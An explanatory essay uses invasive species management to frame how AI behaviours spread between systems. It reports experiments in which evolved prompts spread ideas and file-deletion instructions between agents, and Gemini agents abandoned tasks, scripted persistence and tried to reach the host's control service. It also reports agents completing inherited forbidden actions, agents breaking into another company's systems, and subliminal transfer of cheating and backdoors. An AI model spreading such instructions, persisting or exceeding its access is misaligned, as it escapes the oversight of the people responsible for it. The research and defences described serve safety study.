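# Containing self-propagating AI behaviours: what invasive species management can teach

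## What do invasive species and self-propagating AI behaviours have in common?

An invasive species, such as the Burmese python in Florida, is an organism that people have moved outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. Some AI behaviours seem to spread in a similar way. One system picks up a habit, such as a trick for cheating on a test, and the messages or files it produces make other systems more likely to pick it up. Agriculture ministries, park services and border inspectors have fought biological invasions for decades and have recorded what worked and what didn't. AI developers have very little experience of this kind. They could use these records to avoid some serious mistakes if the two kinds of spread are alike in the respects that matter.

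### How an invasion unfolds

Biologists break an invasion into stages. The first is transport, when people carry an organism out of its home range, on purpose or by accident. The second is introduction, when the organism gets loose in a new place. The third is establishment, when its population keeps itself going without further arrivals. The population may then spread, and this sometimes has an impact, such as damage to native species, crops or human health. Most newcomers drop out at one of these stages.

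In *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2024) summarise a global assessment that drew on more than 13,000 publications and reports. They call a species "alien" if human activity brought it to a region, "established" if it then formed a self-sustaining population, and "invasive" only if it went on to spread and do damage. They count at least 37,000 established alien species worldwide, with evidence of harm for about 3,500, just under one in ten.

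That ratio is uncertain in both directions. The 37,000 excludes species that arrived and died out, so the share of all arrivals that turn harmful must be lower still. But some of the species with no recorded harm may cause it later. Although few species are harmful, Roy and colleagues put their damage at more than $423 billion in 2019, which they regard as a very conservative estimate, and link invasive species to 60% of known extinctions.

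Florida's pythons show why it is hard to identify the few harmful releases in time. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025), a law article, reports that more than 9 million wild-caught reptiles entered the United States through Florida's ports between 1999 and 2010. Yet the Everglades python population most plausibly descends from a small number of pets released before 1985 in the mangroves near Flamingo. An owner who released a snake there had some reason to expect no lasting effect, since a lone animal will probably not find a mate and may well starve. Public alarm came about twenty years later, helped by a 2005 photograph of a thirteen-foot python that had burst with a six-foot alligator inside it. Raccoon and opossum numbers in the Everglades have since dropped by 99%, and rabbits have effectively disappeared.

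In invasive species management, a pathway is the route by which a species arrives, such as the pet trade, the plant trade or the ballast water that ships carry for stability. A vector is the individual carrier on that route, such as a wooden pallet or a ship's hull. According to Roy and colleagues, the global movement of species mirrors the networks of shipping and air traffic, and regions that import more goods have more alien species.

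Propagule pressure helps to explain that link. A propagule is anything that can found a population (a seed, a pregnant female, a breeding pair), and propagule pressure is how many of them arrive and how often. It matters because one cold winter can wipe out a small population, and its members may never meet. When animals or plants do worse because there are few of them, ecologists call this an Allee effect. A strong Allee effect creates a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. A single released python is probably below that size, but repeated releases in the same place can push a population above it.

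The lag between a newcomer's arrival and its visible spread or harm varies widely. Lionfish and the Zika virus spread fast and did damage at once, but decades can pass before anyone records the effects of an invasive tree or marine species. So today's list of invaders partly reflects the trade of a generation ago, and some of the species that will cause trouble in 2050 have already arrived.

Meanwhile, removal gets harder. A team has to search every place where the species might live, and a few survivors can restart the population, so both the cost and the chance of failure rise with the occupied area. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of 1,550 documented eradications succeeded, but the successes were mainly against vertebrates on islands. For species already widespread on a continent, success rates are extremely low and costs extremely high, and in the sea eradication is almost impossible.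 Removal is therefore cheapest early, but because of the lag, nobody can tell at that point whether the species will be one of the nine in ten that turn out to be harmless.

### What spreads between AI systems

In AI, a model is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Its weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. A training run sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly in response to examples or rewards. Afterwards they normally stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its context is the text it has to work from at a given moment, including its instructions, the results of earlier steps and any messages from other agents. The context usually disappears when the task ends, so many agents also keep a memory file of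 notes that they write in one session and read in the next.

A propagating AI behaviour is a behaviour that, once an AI system adopts it, makes other systems more likely to adopt it. Nothing in that definition requires harm. A neat way of fixing a software bug can propagate too, just as an alien species can settle in and bother no one. The terms from biology carry over without much strain:

| Term | For a species | For an AI behaviour |
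|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Pet trade, ballast water | Shared file store, message channel, training data |
| Vector | One crate or ship | One message, file or document |
| Propagule pressure | How many individuals arrive, and how often | How many systems meet the behaviour, and how often |
| Establishment | The population lasts without new arrivals | The behaviour lasts after its first source is gone |
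| Lag | Years between arrival and visible harm | Time between first adoption and visible harm |

People often confuse three things when they talk about AI "spreading". One is the spread of a behaviour. If an agent finds that it can fool the program that grades its work, and other agents see its results and do the same, the behaviour has spread even if each agent writes its own code. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, was largely this kind of spread. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, interprets the published accounts as a case of ideas passing between agents over a shared message board, with no sign that agents made full copies of themselves.

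Text can also spread and carry a behaviour with it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outside agents, describes the simplest version, which Lee and Tiwari named "prompt infection" in 2024. An attacker plants instructions in text that one agent passes to another. The instructions tell the receiving agent to take some action and to pass them on, so every agent that follows them infects the next. A compromised agent may also reword the instructions, much as some computer viruses alter their own code, so a search for the original wording will miss the later versions.

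The third thing is a copy of the model, whose weights move to another machine and run there. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* distinguishes this from the spread of an agent's "personality", and notes that copying weights is hard for a model partly because the files are so large. But *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws in the machines that hosted them. The OpenAI agents did not do this. As the policy writer Dean Ball observed in a September 2026 essay on Hyperdimensional, their weights stayed on OpenAI's own hardware, where someone could have shut them down as a last resort.

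These differences determine what removal would involve. Shutting down a stray copy of a model removes that copy. Deleting an infectious text from a shared store protects agents that haven't read it yet, but not those that have already saved its contents to their memory files. A behaviour can outlast the text, because a new agent may pick it up from its neighbours' results, or a later training run may build it into the weights. Biosecurity has the most to offer against behaviours and texts, because they spread through ordinary channels that people keep open for good reasons, much as invasive species spread through trade. A model that steals computing power to run copies of itself is more like a break-in, which computer security has its own methods for handling.

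### Who has made the comparison, and for what

Few people have compared self-propagating AI to invasive species. Ball does so in the Hyperdimensional essay, which is about "self-sovereign" agents that would pay for their own computing and whose weights would sit in no single place that a person could switch off. Ball thinks their arrival is inevitable and says the best analogy is the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem, in this case the entire digital world. The essay argues for a kind of coexistence. Ball thinks a total ban would push such agents towards crime, and would instead give each one a permanent identifier, let the lawful ones trade, and shut the criminal ones out of the economy and freeze their assets. The essay takes from ecology the idea that a newcomer can live as a predator, a parasite or a useful partner, and that human institutions will influence which. But Ball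 doesn't draw on any actual introduction of a species, and the evidence from these supports a different policy. Roy and colleagues conclude that prevention is the most cost-effective option. Ball would reply that nobody can prevent self-sovereign AI, which may be true, but the analogy with species is no evidence for it.

Stone and Stone, who are lawyers, have more to say about real animals. They worry about machines that keep running after their owners have died, moved away or gone bankrupt. A driverless taxi, for instance, could earn fares, pay for its own power and roam the streets indefinitely. As with Florida's pythons, there may be nobody to sue. Stone and Stone review federal and Florida law on exotic animals and propose similar rules for machines, including licences for producers and owners, tags on individual machines, criminal penalties for letting one loose, and a fund, paid into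 before anything goes wrong, for bounties and repairs. The fund is their most useful idea, because it covers a cost that would otherwise fall on the public. The article is weaker on spread, because an abandoned taxi does not multiply as pythons do. To make the comparison hold, Stone and Stone have to look ahead to machines that build other machines. They also concede that Florida seems to be losing its fight with the pythons, so it would be odd to copy its laws without first asking why they failed.

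Chassang's paper comes closest to discussing propagating behaviour, though it draws on research about bacteria and insurgents. Most of it describes a game in which AI agents run farms, trade hops and barley to make beer, and choose how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Generous farms expand more slowly, so selection works against generosity. In simulations of 100 farms over 100 rounds, farms that started with a plain rule to give humans at least half of their beer gave about 14% over the whole run. Farms that also refused to trade with ungenerous partners, and relaxed the refusal when generosity became rare, gave 33%.

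In the paper's closing discussion, Chassang compares AI agents with bacteria and insurgents. Bacteria pass useful genes to one another on plasmids, small rings of DNA that can cross between species, and a strategy can similarly pass between unrelated AI agents in a file or a message. Antibiotic doses too weak to kill bacteria favour the resistant ones, and Chassang infers that agents learn from weak safeguards how to get round safeguards, and that what they learn can then spread. He adds the comparison with insurgents because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can plan. Governments that defeat insurgencies rely on information from the surrounding population, so Chassang suggests training ordinary agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in others. The paper presents these ideas as a research agenda, which includes working out where the analogies fail. The paper's game also differs from the incident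 used to illustrate it, because whole farms multiply in the game, whereas ideas multiplied in the incident.

The most exact borrowing from ecology is a piece of mathematics. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the Allee effect to a population of *N* agents that work together to add more agents, either by starting new ones on stolen computing power or by recruiting agents that are already running. In each interval their joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and, if it does, adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the agents is lost to shutdowns, expired budgets and the like. The expected change per interval is then

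*N* × (κ*p*(*N*) − μ),

so the population grows only when *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. If agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many of them there are, and no critical population exists. If they pool their discoveries, *p*(*N*) rises with *N*, and a group that would dwindle at one size can take off at another. In the authors' worked example 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to break even. A laboratory that tested those 16 would see a shrinking population and might feel reassured, yet the same agents would pass the threshold at about 463. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes, among other things, that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, which is doubtful. Still, it gives propagule pressure a definite meaning for AI, and it shows how a small test can mislead.

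A related debate asks whether AI systems could start to evolve. Rainey (2023) compared self-replicating AI with viruses and other invasive organisms. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, where they don't. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's AI is still thoroughly domesticated. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess how far a system could evolve before deciding what controls it needs. Their proposal is about as close as this literature comes to the checks that a quarantine service runs on an imported plant.

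The literature is small, and most of it is less than two years old. None of these works tests the comparison against biosecurity records, which include how often a screening questionnaire wrongly cleared a weed, what share of infested cargo got past inspectors, and how large an infestation could grow before eradication stopped working.

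## How does a behaviour spread from one AI system to another?

A quarantine service has to know how pests arrive before it can decide what to inspect. AI behaviours can spread between systems in at least four ways: through agents' messages and memory files, through the work and computer systems that agents share, through the data that developers use for training, and through people who copy text between chatbots. In most experiments on these routes, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the results show what can spread by a route but provide much less evidence about how often this happens.

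### Messages and memory files

The fullest study of spread by message is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which uses that name for an idea or goal that propagates. In one experiment, six agents work on a software project. Five start without a mind virus. They draw tasks from a common list, share a workspace, send private messages and keep a memory file each. The sixth, the seed, can only send messages. Its system prompt (the standing instructions an agent sees throughout a session) tells it to hold an idea and spread it. Nobody knew in advance which wording would work, so the team had another model rewrite the seed's prompt over several generations and kept the versions that spread the idea best.

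Each run lasts 30 turns. At the end, every clean agent gets a notice that its context is about to disappear and one last chance to write in its memory file. Another model then scores the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly argues for the idea, counts as adoption. The test is strict because an agent that only chats about the idea fails it. It can also miss cases of adoption. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes wrote nothing to memory, apparently because the model handled the task poorly.

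The team tried two fairly harmless ideas, the welfare of whales and the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, world dominance by a single country and the supremacy of AI over people. The harmless ideas spread on nearly every model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned their coding tasks and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. In one trial out of 20, they also tried to reach the control service of the machine that hosted them.

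Adoption depended heavily on which agents the seed could message. It was low when the seed could reach only one colleague, who could reach the others, because the idea seldom got past that agent. Most of the success when the seed could message all five colleagues therefore came from its own persistent messaging, which invasion biologists would call high propagule pressure. That success doesn't show that the idea could establish itself once the seed had gone.

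To test whether a behaviour could spread between agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, then both lose their context and keep only their files. Any newly infected agents then meet fresh ones, for up to ten hops. Each agent also has a "soul" file that describes its character and aims. The software inserts this file into the system prompt at every session, and the agent is free to edit it.

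The ideas from the first experiment did poorly on the chain, so the team evolved new versions there. Some lasted ten hops with their content mostly intact, while others changed as they spread. A message about the rights of AI systems shrank to a custom of treating the next agent as real, and a message about American dominance became a concern for the type of computer the agents ran on. These changed versions spread just as well, but a search for the original would miss them, as it would miss reworded prompt infections.

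The versions that changed least told each agent to copy them word for word. The team used the same method to spread four instructions to act, which ranged from planting an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent with one of these in its soul file, an editable file that feeds straight into the system prompt, infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The figure was 17% when the instruction was in another file, mostly because the agent woke up, overlooked the file and never mentioned the instruction. Editable files that feed into the system prompt are therefore a much better habitat for such instructions than ordinary notes.

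Stronger models aren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the instruction from its soul file and warned its partner. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding group, was about as susceptible to the action instructions as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The best protection, and the easiest to add, was a short paragraph in the soul file that warned of self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This stopped the spread almost completely. The team then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to evolve more than 150 new versions of the ideas to get past the warning, but none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded infected partners to clean their files.

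That result is impressive, but it probably doesn't extend to every propagating behaviour. All the evolved texts openly instructed agents to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. An agent that sees a neighbour's trick for passing a test and copies it because it works has received no such instruction. The team didn't test such behaviours, and they acknowledge that subtler viruses might exist. They point to work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), in which one agent shifts the preferences of others through ordinary-looking conversation.

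Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses in the wild. They searched 1.4 million posts, up to March 2026, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 in which some 400 accounts tried to spread one. Several looked like outbreaks at first, but in nearly every case a few accounts had written most of the posts, and everyone else stopped when they did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception. It lasted slightly longer, perhaps because people had taken an interest in it. The search used keywords for explicit attempts, so it reveals little about habits that agents pick up from one another without being asked. For explicit mind viruses, it supports the team's view that the danger is real but limited for now, since there were many introductions but no clear sign of establishment.

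### Shared work and shared systems

Agents also take over one another's unfinished work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested what happens when that work is already going wrong. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios drawn from areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each, the agent can inspect the situation, take a forbidden action or fix the problem safely.

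Every model faced each scenario in three forms. In the first it got a legitimate task, and in the second a direct request for the forbidden action. In the third it inherited the record of an earlier agent, which had received the same harmful request, looked into the matter and was just about to act. The only new instruction was "Continue". A protected log recorded whether the model then carried out the forbidden action. These are the results for the four models that could take over the record in its original format:

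| Model | Harm on legitimate task | Harm on direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Comparing the 0–5% rate of harm on legitimate tasks with the 40–95% rate after inheriting unsafe work exaggerates the effect of inheritance, because the inherited record contains a harmful request and the legitimate task doesn't. It is fairer to compare inheritance with a direct harmful request, and the increase is then between 5 and 45 percentage points. The 95% also comes from a Qwen model with weakened refusals, which Wu and colleagues had used to write the unsafe records. The other three models were still two to four times as likely to do harm when they inherited the harmful plan as work in progress as when they were asked directly.

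A follow-up test suggests why. The team cut the records short at various points and gave them to two of the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in 60 attempts, although it stalled rather than fixing anything. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60, always when the shortened record still contained a complete action. A complete action seems to spread the behaviour much more effectively than the reasoning that led to it. The team treat this as exploratory, since they didn't vary the records' length and contents separately.

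Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows agents are susceptible once someone has exposed them to unsafe work, but doesn't demonstrate an outbreak. They wrote the unsafe records on purpose, ran each scenario once per condition, and never checked whether an agent that had done harm would pass the plan on. They also used too few legitimate tasks to show how often agents go wrong unprompted. Zero failures in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

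The same team audited 14 public set-ups for unintended channels and found several where agents tested in parallel might be able to communicate, although developers often assume that they can't. With mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two supposedly separate environments joined the same network by default, and the researchers could place a message in one and read it from the other. Switching off the network closed the channel. Another tool, Harbor, gave each environment its own network, and the researchers couldn't read the message across environments. No AI model took part in these checks, so they show only that a path existed. Agents do sometimes find such paths, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared ideas on an unauthorised message board.

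A company can look for these channels within its own systems and shut them. This gets harder as its agents begin to deal with the agents of customers, suppliers and strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some failures will then arise between organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### Training data

Once training has built a behaviour into a model's weights, every copy of the model has it, even without a message or file to sustain it. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so the behaviour can also pass from one generation to the next.

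OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the clearest documented case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins frequently. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

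The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without that personality, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which a model learns the habit from the reward, its answers go into the training data, and training on them strengthens the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which used the word more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. How much of this came from recycled answers is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't report a test that separates their effect from other effects of training. The delay in finding the cause is more worrying. Staff first noticed the goblins in November, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when they found the cause months later, so they had to add an instruction to suppress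 the habit.

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that contain no visible trace of it. This makes the trait harder to screen for than mentions of goblins, which a text search can find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat far more often than before.

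A student model picks up a teacher's behaviours most readily when both start from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on one task then tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the two models share starting weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

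More serious traits than a fondness for cats can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) pushed a teacher model to cheat in a chess environment where cheating was the only way to win. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The team also passed on part of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

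The chess students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text. These probabilities carry more information than the text itself, and nobody can scrape them from a web page. But ordinary text was enough in another experiment, where a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

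Subliminal learning also fails in many conditions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, and got no transfer in either direction. Transfer between different kinds of model may still be possible. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between them.

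The method of training matters too. Nief and colleagues saw the effect only with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the set-up. That seems right for the classic experiment, but LoRA is widely used, so an effect confined to it could still occur often.

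Even where the effect occurs, it is hard to predict. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its training tasks, but in the text summarising task, a love of whales passed almost perfectly and a love of giraffes didn't pass at all. The same paper offers a way to detect and block the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour. A test for the original trait would then miss it.

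The comparison with invasions depends most on whether a trait survives repeated copying. Vo and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on numbers from the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation of students in 56% of answers, and the tenth in 21%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The trait faded slowly, and ten generations weren't enough to tell whether it would eventually vanish. The conditions also favoured transmission. The team had picked two of their three lineages because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, and each student learned from a single source. Real training sets mix text from many sources, and nobody knows how that would affect transmission.

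A trait can also be present in a model without appearing in its answers. After the system prompt was removed, the tenth-generation models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the original teachers. So a test that finds nothing may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt, just as an empty trap doesn't prove that an island is free of rats.

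### People

People can carry a behaviour between AI systems that aren't connected to each other. In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that they had "awakened" a conscious being in it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and found that these personas shared a style, full of spirals, recursion and mystical symbols. Many of them encouraged their users to help bring out more personas.

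Users spread the behaviour by sharing text. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer records of one particular persona, which let a user revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Some people pasted messages back and forth so that two personas could talk, and CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a user who joked that they were being used as "copy and paste bots". Users also shared manifestos, many of them written in the hope that they would end up in the training data of future models. If that worked, the behaviour would have moved from shared text to another pathway, training data.

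There is good evidence that people passed this text around, since they did it in public, but much weaker evidence that the text caused the personas. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. That suggests some seeds work, but the sample was tiny and the judgement informal. Lopez also reports that nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, mostly with the model GPT-4o, which seemed to produce such personas without any seed. Thousands of people using the same model could get similar results independently, just as the same weed can appear in many gardens whose owners bought the same contaminated seed mix.

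Later events fit this explanation fairly well. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, discusses what we would expect to see if the personas were evolving parasites. In its comments, a forum moderator estimates that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and someone who had tracked the original cases found only about half still active. Another commenter says that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers after GPT-4o was withdrawn. If shared text had been the main cause, the personas should have kept multiplying on other models. But these are impressions, and nobody in the discussion had counted cases before and after the withdrawal.

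The table sets out the pathways, with the strongest evidence for each and its main gap.

| Pathway | What passes on | What carries it | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | An idea, goal or instruction | Private messages, posts | Ideas spread from one seed among six agents (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Weak over a second hop; no clear case of sustained spread on Moltbook |
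| Memory and soul files | The same, often word for word | Files that an agent reads when it starts | Spread over ten hops, despite the loss of context each time (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Artificial set-up; a short warning stops it |
| Inherited work | A plan or half-finished action | Records of an earlier agent's work | Harm in 40–95% of cases after exposure (Wu and colleagues) | No test of onward spread |
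| Unintended shared systems | Anything an agent can write down | Common networks, workspaces, accounts | A test message crossed between "separate" environments (Wu and colleagues) | No agents took part in the test |
| Training data, visible trait | A habit of style or behaviour | Model-written text reused in training | Goblins in successive GPT models (OpenAI) | Share due to reused text unknown |
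| Training data, hidden trait | A preference, skill or tendency to cheat | Unrelated text or numbers from a similar model | Owl preference still present after ten generations (Vo and colleagues) | Depends heavily on model, prompt and training method |
| People | A persona | Prompts and files copied between chatbots | Public sharing of seeds and spores (Lopez) | No counts; one model may explain most cases |

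## Can screening before entry tell harmful newcomers from harmless ones?

About two thirds of the foreign plants that now grow wild in Australia were brought in for gardens or farms, according to *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010). Anyone who wants to import a new plant has to ask, so officials can refuse, whereas a stowaway insect arrives without warning. The release of an AI model offers a similar chance to refuse entry, because the developer decides when it happens. Since 1997 Australian officials have screened new plants before import with a weed risk assessment, a scored questionnaire that predicts whether a plant will become a weed. Other countries have copied and tested it, so there is now a long record of how well screening before entry works.

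### How the questionnaire works

Australian quarantine used to concentrate on keeping out known weeds and their close relatives. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith, 1999) describes the procedure that replaced this. Officials first confirm what the plant is and check whether it already grows in Australia or appears on a list of permitted or prohibited species. If neither is true, an assessor fills in a questionnaire about the plant. Plants with unclear results may go on to further study.

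Paul Pheloung developed the questionnaire while at the Western Australian Department of Agriculture. It has up to 49 questions, most of them answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". The national Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* requires a minimum number of answers but allows gaps, so assessors can score rare or little-known species. EPPO's *The Australian Weed Risk Assessment System* (2008), a summary by the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, lists the questions. Some concern climate and history, such as whether the species suits Australian conditions and whether it has gone wild or become a weed elsewhere. Others concern its biology, such as whether it has thorns, poisons livestock or smothers other plants, whether birds carry its seeds, and whether it grows back after being cut.

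Most answers add or subtract one point, but a few count for more. A highly domesticated plant loses three points, and a water plant gains five. The questions about climate match have no points of their own. They act as a multiplier on the plant's record elsewhere, so a history as a farm weed counts for more if it comes from a climate like Australia's. The assessor adds up the points and applies two cut-offs:

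- below 1, the plant may come in;
- above 6, it may not;
- from 1 to 6, it stays out until somebody has evaluated it further.

Water hyacinth, a floating plant from South America, shows how the points add up. Gardeners took it around the world for its flowers, and it now chokes waterways on several continents. The table scores it as if it had never reached Australia and somebody had applied to import it. The points come from the scoring sheet, which the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has used in training. The table covers only questions with a fairly clear answer.

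| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates a broad range of climates? | Yes | +1 |
| Has gone wild outside its native range? | Yes | +2 |
| Weed of farmland elsewhere? | Yes | +4 |
| Weed of natural areas elsewhere? | Yes | +4 |
| Grows in water? | Yes | +5 |
| Forms dense thickets? | Yes (floating mats) | +1 |
| Produces viable seed? | Yes | +1 |
| Regrows from fragments? | Yes | +1 |
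| Can reproduce within a year? | Yes | +1 |
| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes | +1 |
| Does water spread it? | Yes | +1 |
| Do its seeds survive for more than a year? | Yes | +1 |
| Do herbicides control it well? | Yes | −1 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

Water hyacinth scores 22, far above the cut-off of 6. Without the ten points for its record elsewhere, it would still score 12, but five of those are for growing in water. A land plant with no such record and otherwise the same answers would score 7, only just enough for rejection.

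### How accurate it is

Pheloung, Williams and Halloy (1999) tested the questionnaire on 370 species that had been in Australia long enough to show how they behave. It rejected or held back every serious weed and rejected only 7% of the harmless plants. These figures overstate the questionnaire's accuracy, because the developers set the cut-offs using the same 370 species.

Tests in other places are more informative. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared results from six regions, including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. On average, assessors rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, by the same group, reports on the Florida test, which covered 158 species from 52 plant families.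 The questionnaire, with a second screen for unclear cases, met every accuracy target the group had set.

That second screen came from Hawaii. It reapplies a few of the original questions, in a fixed order, to plants with middling scores, and has separate versions for trees and herbs. For instance, a shade-tolerant tree whose seeds are spread by birds fails. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, reports that the screen cut the share of undecided plants from 27% to 10%.

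Gordon also asked how much the questionnaire would hinder importers. The team scored 100 plant species that had entered the United States since 1995, too recently for most invaders among them to have become evident, using only information from outside the continental United States. Under the questionnaire, more than 70% would have been admitted, about 20% would have needed further evaluation, and fewer than 10% would have been rejected. Australian officials have refused a larger share, though this may simply be because the plants were different. EPPO reports that of the 1,000 proposals they assessed between 1997 and 2003, they refused 30%, allowed 46% and set aside 24% for further evaluation.

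We can't tell from these figures how many of the 300 refused plants would have become weeds, because nobody planted them. Officials will never find out which of the plants they refused were harmless, though they will eventually notice a weed they let in.

Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, found that five questions were enough to reproduce the full 49-question assessment's outcome for 71% of species. The questions were whether people spread the plant by accident, whether it has weedy relatives, whether it is a weed elsewhere, whether it copes well with cutting, ploughing or fire, and whether it reproduces without seed. The 71% measures agreement with the full questionnaire, not with what the plants later did. Still, most of the 49 questions seem to add little, and a test for something other than plants could probably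 start with a short list.

### Where it goes wrong

The questionnaire's most serious weakness as a model for AI is its reliance on a record of invasion elsewhere. Researchers examined this using pines, which foresters have planted all over the world. They scored 115 pine species for New Zealand and for Great Britain, then compared the scores with what had happened to each species. The scores helped to predict which pines would go wild, but not how far they would then spread. Without information about how each pine had behaved in other countries, the scores could no longer reliably separate the species that went wild from those that didn't.

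Weber and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the questionnaire can catch plants with no history of being weeds elsewhere, because that history was not the first question on which their simplified model divided the species. The two findings are compatible. A plant with no record can score high enough for rejection, as the imaginary land plant above did, but in the pine test such scores were often wrong among close relatives.

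Smith found that accuracy also varies between plant families. Grasses and daisies make up a third of Australia's officially listed noxious weeds. The questionnaire caught 95% of the weedy species in the daisy family, but it cleared none of the harmless daisies or grasses tested. It may therefore keep out weeds from these families partly by keeping out their harmless relatives too. Among legumes, scores didn't differ significantly between weeds and non-weeds once Smith had allowed for how closely the species were related.

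The results also depend on who does the scoring. Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, found that different teams required different amounts of evidence before answering yes, and tested samples with different shares of weeds. When they applied some of these variations to the Florida data, overall accuracy changed little. A particular plant near a cut-off could still get a different result, however.

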